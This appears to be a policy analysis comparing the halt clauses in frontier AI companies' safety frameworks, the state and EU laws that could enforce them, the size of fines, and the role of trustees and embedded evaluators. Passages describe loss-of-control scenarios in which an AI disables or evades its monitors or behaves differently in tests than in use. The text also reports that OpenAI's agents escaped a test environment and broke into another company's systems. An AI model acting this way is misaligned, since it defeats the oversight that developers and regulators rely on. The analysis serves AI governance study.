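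xAI, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, makes a similar promise. In its framework of 30 June, xAI (2026) says it "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it finds the risks acceptable. It does not name anyone who makes that finding.

In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon says that if it cannot adequately mitigate the risks of a model with critical capabilities, "we will not deploy the model until" it has added appropriate safeguards. Amazon describes the framework as consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments, but those commitments cover development as well as deployment. Under Amazon's clause, it could keep training the model and building on it indefinitely.

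Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit, according to its *Frontier Safety* page. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), does not say that the company will stop. It lists conditions under which the company will consider a dangerous model's remaining risk acceptable, one of which is that safeguards work well enough. Google DeepMind requires this before outside release and, for models that could accelerate AI research or evade oversight, before high-risk internal use, but "not further development".

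Further development depends only on protecting the model from theft and tampering, and the company can accept less security than it recommends if it judges that level adequate. A model could therefore fail every alignment test and stay in training as long as the company considered it secure enough.

A reasonable argument for exempting development is that companies also use training to make models safer, so a ban on all further work could leave a company with a dangerous model it was not allowed to fix. But training can be dangerous too. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and it is unclear whether Google DeepMind would treat a test like that as high-risk internal use. The restriction on internal use is still valuable if it covers AI research, because it would keep the company from handing that research to a model it could not control.

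| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The model reaches a listed capability level | Further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release could uniquely enable one | Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Tests find a critical capability, and safeguards fall short | xAI has not found the risks acceptable |
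| Who decides? | "The appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Executive officers or delegates, for deployment | Senior leadership | Nobody named |
| What does the company do? | Holds back release and some internal use | Holds back release and development | "Will pause development and deployment" | "Will not deploy" | Does not proceed; "may temporarily fully shut down" a running system |
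| What allows work to resume? | The remaining risk is acceptable | Validated safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | Mitigation practices catch up | Appropriate safeguards are in place | The risks are acceptable |
| What happens if it does not comply? | It reviews its own adherence | Staff can report breaches internally | Internal audit and board oversight | Nothing stated | Internal compliance reviews |

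None of the five frameworks sets a penalty for the company. Meta's is the most useful on who decides, because it names two positions. In his August essay, Zuckerberg also promised the board a say on releases. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called DeepMind's new governance section thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgement.

### "Uniquely enable"

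Meta's earlier framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Suppose a small group has a 1% chance of carrying out a devastating cyberattack without AI, 20% with a model that a rival has already released, and 21% with Meta's. Meta's model adds 20 percentage points compared with no AI, but only one compared with the rival's model, so Meta could say that its model did not uniquely enable the attack.

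A condition like this restrains only the first company to reach a dangerous capability. It is also less visible than an escape clause. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge lowering its safeguards because of a rival, but a company whose threshold already includes the comparison with rivals has no commitment to set aside, and so nothing to announce.

Meta has now partly abandoned the "uniquely enable" condition, though it remains in one of the two tests for a critical model. For most purposes, Meta asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, and it compares its cyber scenarios with a world without frontier AI. In the example, Meta's model would count for the full 20 points. If releasing a model would help attackers substantially, but no more than a rival's model already does, Meta must add safeguards before release but can continue development, unless development itself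 is dangerous.

Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to what is already available, including models that anyone can download. Google DeepMind says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. If a developer without a framework released a dangerous model, companies with published frameworks would find it easier to justify releasing their own.

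Google DeepMind sensibly limits this argument. It considers the safeguards on other public models when it assesses misuse, but does not list that comparison among the factors for misalignment. OpenAI's escape clause lacks this distinction. For security against theft, however, Google DeepMind allows the comparison for both misuse and misalignment.

### "May temporarily"

xAI's "may temporarily fully shut down" has several hedges in a few words. Because of "may", xAI keeps its word whether it shuts the system down or not. The shutdown would last only until the company had "a more targeted response", and nobody has to show that the response works. It would also apply only if leaving the system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, so xAI could accept a large increase that it considered justified.

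Some discretion makes sense in an emergency, because switching off a model that many people rely on can do harm. Discretion is harder to justify when a company is deciding whether to train a more capable model, since people do not yet depend on that model. xAI uses firmer wording for that decision, "will only proceed", but the commitment depends on what xAI considers acceptable. xAI (2025) said in its December 2025 framework that it was setting out quantitative thresholds, but the June 2026 version gives none.

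Meta promises stronger protection against theft and tampering for models at its high threshold. Oddly, for critical models, which are more dangerous, it promises protection only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Read literally, this would give the cost of security more weight as the danger grew.

### Misuse and misalignment

| Company | Does the framework cover misalignment or loss of control? | Could that stop development? |
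|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, with four scenarios | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, with capability levels | Only if security is inadequate |
| xAI | Yes, with tests but no stated thresholds | Yes, if xAI finds the risk unacceptable |
| Microsoft | Listed since February 2026, without thresholds | Yes, if Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot mitigate |
| Amazon | No | No |

Meta has the most relevant triggers. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. It looks for the failure of two protections, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it in use, instead of trying to predict every disaster that might follow. In two of its scenarios, an AI disables its monitors or learns to evade them. In a third, a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour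 in use.

In the remaining scenario, AI development accelerates until new capabilities and behaviours appear faster than the company can evaluate them. This is very close to alignment falling behind capability. Under Meta's rule, it could stop development even if nobody had found a misaligned model. The rule is much more definite than Zuckerberg's promise to "coordinate and adjust appropriately".

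Meta would still have to decide when the scenario had occurred. Suppose its tests took six weeks and a significantly better model arrived every four weeks. If Meta tested one model at a time, after a year it would have 13 new models and have finished testing about eight. It could call this a breakdown in testing, or it could test only every second model and say that the process was keeping up. Meta gives no figure for when testing would count as having broken down, and it describes its work on these scenarios as at an early stage.

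Google DeepMind's framework rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. Its first misalignment level applies when a model is so aware of its situation, and so good at getting around basic oversight, that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the risk and, if necessary, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. This improves on the earlier version that SaferAI scored, which described the misalignment levels as illustrative and set no criteria for accepting the risk. But the company could still continue training if the safeguards failed.

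Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for loss of control and how much of that risk to accept. Its general promise to pause could cover loss of control, but the company has not yet said how it would recognise the risk. It does have a threshold for a related capability, and rates a model as critical if the model can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

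xAI calls scenarios in which people lose control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It tests for tendencies that might make them more likely, such as deception and sycophancy, but does not say how much deception would be too much.

Amazon's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and it treats the third mainly as a way to make the other two worse. Its promise not to deploy a model publicly would not apply to one that replaced researchers inside the company. Cohere, a smaller company, expressly left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework because it considered research into their likelihood too immature.

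SaferAI found this weakness to be general in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, where the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Even a firm promise to stop is of limited use against misalignment if the company cannot say what evidence would show that its safeguards had failed.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

None of these five companies appears to have announced stopping development of a model or withholding one under its framework. Their models may not have reached the thresholds. A halt could also go unreported, because the companies tie most of their public reporting to releases. Amazon publishes its safety evaluations when it launches a model, and Meta publishes its main reports when it releases one. Google DeepMind "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, but does not promise to tell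 the public.

Meta also says it would update a model's report after a major incident. It could use that update to explain how it applied its framework after one of its models hacked another company.

The clearest public example of a model exceeding a company's capability threshold comes from xAI, and it did not lead to a halt. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI had not yet adopted the draft as its final policy, and the final version it published that August left those thresholds out.

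## Laws and outside evaluators that could enforce a plan

When xAI left its capability thresholds out of its final framework in August 2025, no American law required it to have a framework. California now requires one, New York will from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will from 1 January 2028. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

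A company's promise to stop is tested only when stopping is against its interest. The company is then likely to keep the promise if breaking it would hurt the company more than stopping would, so someone has to notice the breach and be able to penalize the company for it. Otherwise, people who gain nothing by going ahead have to make the decision.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and reviews them when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require the developer to stop if the safeguards fall short, unless its own framework says it will. A company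 could instead write that its managers will discuss the problem, and comply by discussing it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same wording. New York's legislature first passed a stricter version in 2025, which barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed that version before it took effect, and instead requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

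| Law | Must the company have a halt rule? | Must it follow its own framework? | Largest fine | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes, since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Yes, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Yes, from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
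| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Yes, if it signs the code | Yes, if it signs the code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

All three state laws cover misalignment, because they list a model evading its developer's control as one of the causes of catastrophic risk. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

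The laws are weaker on checking whether a company has kept its commitments. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for doing so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require an annual audit from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the company, and must report any material departure from the rules, which include following the framework. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. The auditor has no power to stop a company from skipping a promised pause, and would probably discover that it had done so only after the model was in use.

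Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, but the definition of these incidents is narrow. If a developer's AI agents broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July, but injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, the developer generally would not have to report it. The main exception is if the agents deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

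The state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. A company's framework might cover such models anyway, but these laws do not require it to. California's technology department must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027.

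The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Its AI Act requires developers of models above that level to assess and reduce the most serious risks. The safety chapter of its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signatories agree to define measurable risk levels, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have used those levels to judge the risks acceptable. xAI signed this chapter, which may explain why its framework also promises that it "will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable. Meta refused to sign the code.

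An example framework that METR drew mainly from the code's third draft covers loss of control alongside cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation, so a signatory could not easily ignore misalignment. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act is the only one of the four laws that lets a government agency take a dangerous model off the market. But the company chooses what counts as acceptable, and it gives its full framework to the EU's AI Office without necessarily publishing it. The Act concerns models on the European market, so it is less clear how it applies to a model a company keeps for its own research.

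A federal law could displace the state laws, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government block training as well as release. However, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought a bill Anthropic had drafted would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

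### How much a fine would hurt

The state laws put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17.5 hours of revenue. For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine is about ten minutes of revenue.

| Largest fine for one violation | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $50 billion in revenue |
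|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | 0.2%, or 17.5 hours of revenue | 0.002%, or 10.5 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations: $3 million | 0.6%, or 2.2 days | 0.006%, or 32 minutes |
| EU: 3% or €15 million | At least 3%, or 11 days | 3%, or 11 days |

Suppose the larger company has promised to pause, and pausing would delay a model worth $10 billion a year by six weeks. Keeping the promise would cost it about $1.15 billion in sales. At a maximum of $1 million per violation, California would need to prove more than 1,100 violations to impose a penalty that large. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations if a company trains for 30 days when it should have paused, but even one violation per day would bring at most $30 million in penalties.

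The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, more than the sales the company would lose by keeping its promise. But if the company thought its chance of receiving that fine was below about 77%, it could still expect to gain by breaking the promise.

Legislators considered larger penalties. According to a California Legislature analysis, changes to SB 53 included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York reduced its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The original $30 million fine would have been 6% of revenue for a company at the threshold, but trivial for the largest developers.

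Besides the fine, a lawsuit would hurt a company by making its broken promise public, which a company selling shares to the public has particular reason to avoid. But only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York expressly bars private lawsuits over violations. California lets employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Someone who only relied on the company's promise has no clear way to enforce it under either law.

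### Why enforcement can weaken a promise

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Suppose two companies have the same safeguards. One writes that it will stop training within 48 hours if its safeguards fail a test, and the other writes that it will "consider appropriate measures" if they do. Both have met the duty to publish, but the attorney general can enforce only the first company's commitment.

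This incentive grows with the size of the fine. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will break a specific promise and receive the maximum fine, the expected cost of making that promise is $100,000 in California, which is too little to justify much effort to avoid. At the EU's maximum, the expected cost for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $150 million. So raising the fines without specifying what a framework must contain could lead companies to write vaguer frameworks.

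A bill before the New York State Senate (2026), introduced in May, would require regulators to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. If the regulators required a halt rule with a measurable trigger, a company could no longer protect itself by leaving one out.

The laws also make it harder to weaken an existing promise. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so the public finds out. But a company that wants to avoid a promised pause can still rewrite the promise first and explain the change afterwards.

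A company can also avoid liability by moving its promise to a document that the law does not cover. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. It said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy, reflecting what it believed best practice should be even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. The RSP then still contained the promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew less than two months after SB 53 took effect. If California accepts that only the compliance framework is binding, the state's strongest new tool never applied to the best-known promise of this kind.

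Anthropic also says in the current RSP that it keeps the policy separate from its compliance framework so that the policy can focus on the measures it considers most important, without expanding to meet every legal obligation. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as human extinction, while SB 53 sets the threshold at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. These are sensible reasons to keep the documents apart. The compliance framework is broader in some ways. It covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic removed from the RSP's risk categories in February, according to Williams and Freund.

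There is no good evidence that Anthropic separated the documents to escape its promise, but the separation does make the promise harder to enforce. This conflicts with the company's earlier praise for enforcement. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic listed among the law's merits that developers would answer for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties", and gave its RSP as an example of the practices the law would formalise. In its December post, it added that companies would no longer be able to abandon such commitments quietly. Anthropic did explain its change in public, so it met the standard it had praised in that respect.

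SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that promised to pause while planning not to could therefore be liable, even if it made the promise in a voluntary policy. It probably would not be liable if it made the promise in good faith and later changed its mind.

Evidence from other companies on how SB 53 affected drafting is mixed. xAI wrote in December 2025 that it was setting quantitative thresholds, but published none in the version that followed SB 53. Meta's newer clause is arguably stricter than the one it replaced. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that the choices California makes in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One of those choices is how detailed a document must be for the state to accept it as a framework.

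### Trustees and attorneys general

A company can also bind itself by giving part of the decision to people who do not profit from it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies largely on the danger from other companies' models. A refusal would deny Anthropic its most likely excuse for continuing with an unsafe model. The trust has no such veto if Anthropic concludes its model is safe enough.

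The trust can also make it easier for directors to choose a pause that investors dislike. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic has warned investors its governance structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers. This is a risk for investors, but it helps a board that needs to give up revenue for safety. However, shareholders who wanted more caution would find the directors just as hard to remove.

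Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. This gives the trustees a regular chance to tell the public if they think the company has fallen short.

A committee at OpenAI has more explicit power to halt releases. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company restructure on condition that its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards, including halting a model's release. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI could rewrite its Preparedness Framework more easily than it could drop these conditions.

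This makes clear who decides, but the conditions do not say when the committee must act. The committee's halting power applies to releases, so OpenAI could arguably keep training a model the committee had blocked, or use it for research. Few of the nonprofit's directors are outsiders, since most also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair does not. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the committee has ever halted a release, or what part it played in the decision to slow Astra.

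### Evaluators inside the companies

Trustees and regulators can act only on what they know, and they learn most of it from the company. Embedded evaluators are meant to change that. In September 2026, Anthropic said it would give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Other evaluators at Anthropic see less and have more limited rights to publish.

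In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has its own scope, so the four organizations' access to OpenAI may vary.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What can they see? | Much of what employees see | Whatever falls within each agreed scope |
| What can they publish? | Their own conclusions; Anthropic can redact any non-public information | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
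| What can they stop? | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |

METR has less power than a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business. METR is inside the company at the company's invitation and can only publish. If it reported that Anthropic had broken a promise, someone else would have to act on the report.

In its first assessment, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know where the gaps are, although they have to trust METR about what they contain. This is an improvement on a company's own report, where readers may not know that anything is missing.

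METR also now works inside both companies. Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on evidence about its rivals, which it will often lack. An evaluator with access to several companies could supply some of that evidence without revealing their secrets, for example by publishing whether each had made a strong argument for safety. Neither company appears to have asked an evaluator to do this.

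### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

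The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI could have a legitimate reason to punish careless handling of secrets, even if the recipient was a safety organisation. But if staff do not know what they may tell an evaluator, they will probably say less than the rules allow. OpenAI gave METR embedded access about five weeks later, and the value of that access depends partly on whether employees now feel safe talking to METR.

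SB 53 would offer limited help to a safety employee who reports that a company ignored its own halt rule. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. This part of the law does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it would protect the employee for telling the attorney general but not for telling METR. Legislators could close the gap by adding evaluators to the list of recipients.

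### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed earlier that month.

Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Microsoft, which has made the clearest promise to pause, is not one of the six. Minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies keep to this schedule, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

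The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no fine. The January standards could still gain some legal force through state laws. California, New York and Illinois require a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards into its framework, and to follow that framework. If the standards included a rule for halting development and a company adopted it, a state attorney general could enforce it. But the company could instead write that it had considered the standards and chosen a different approach.
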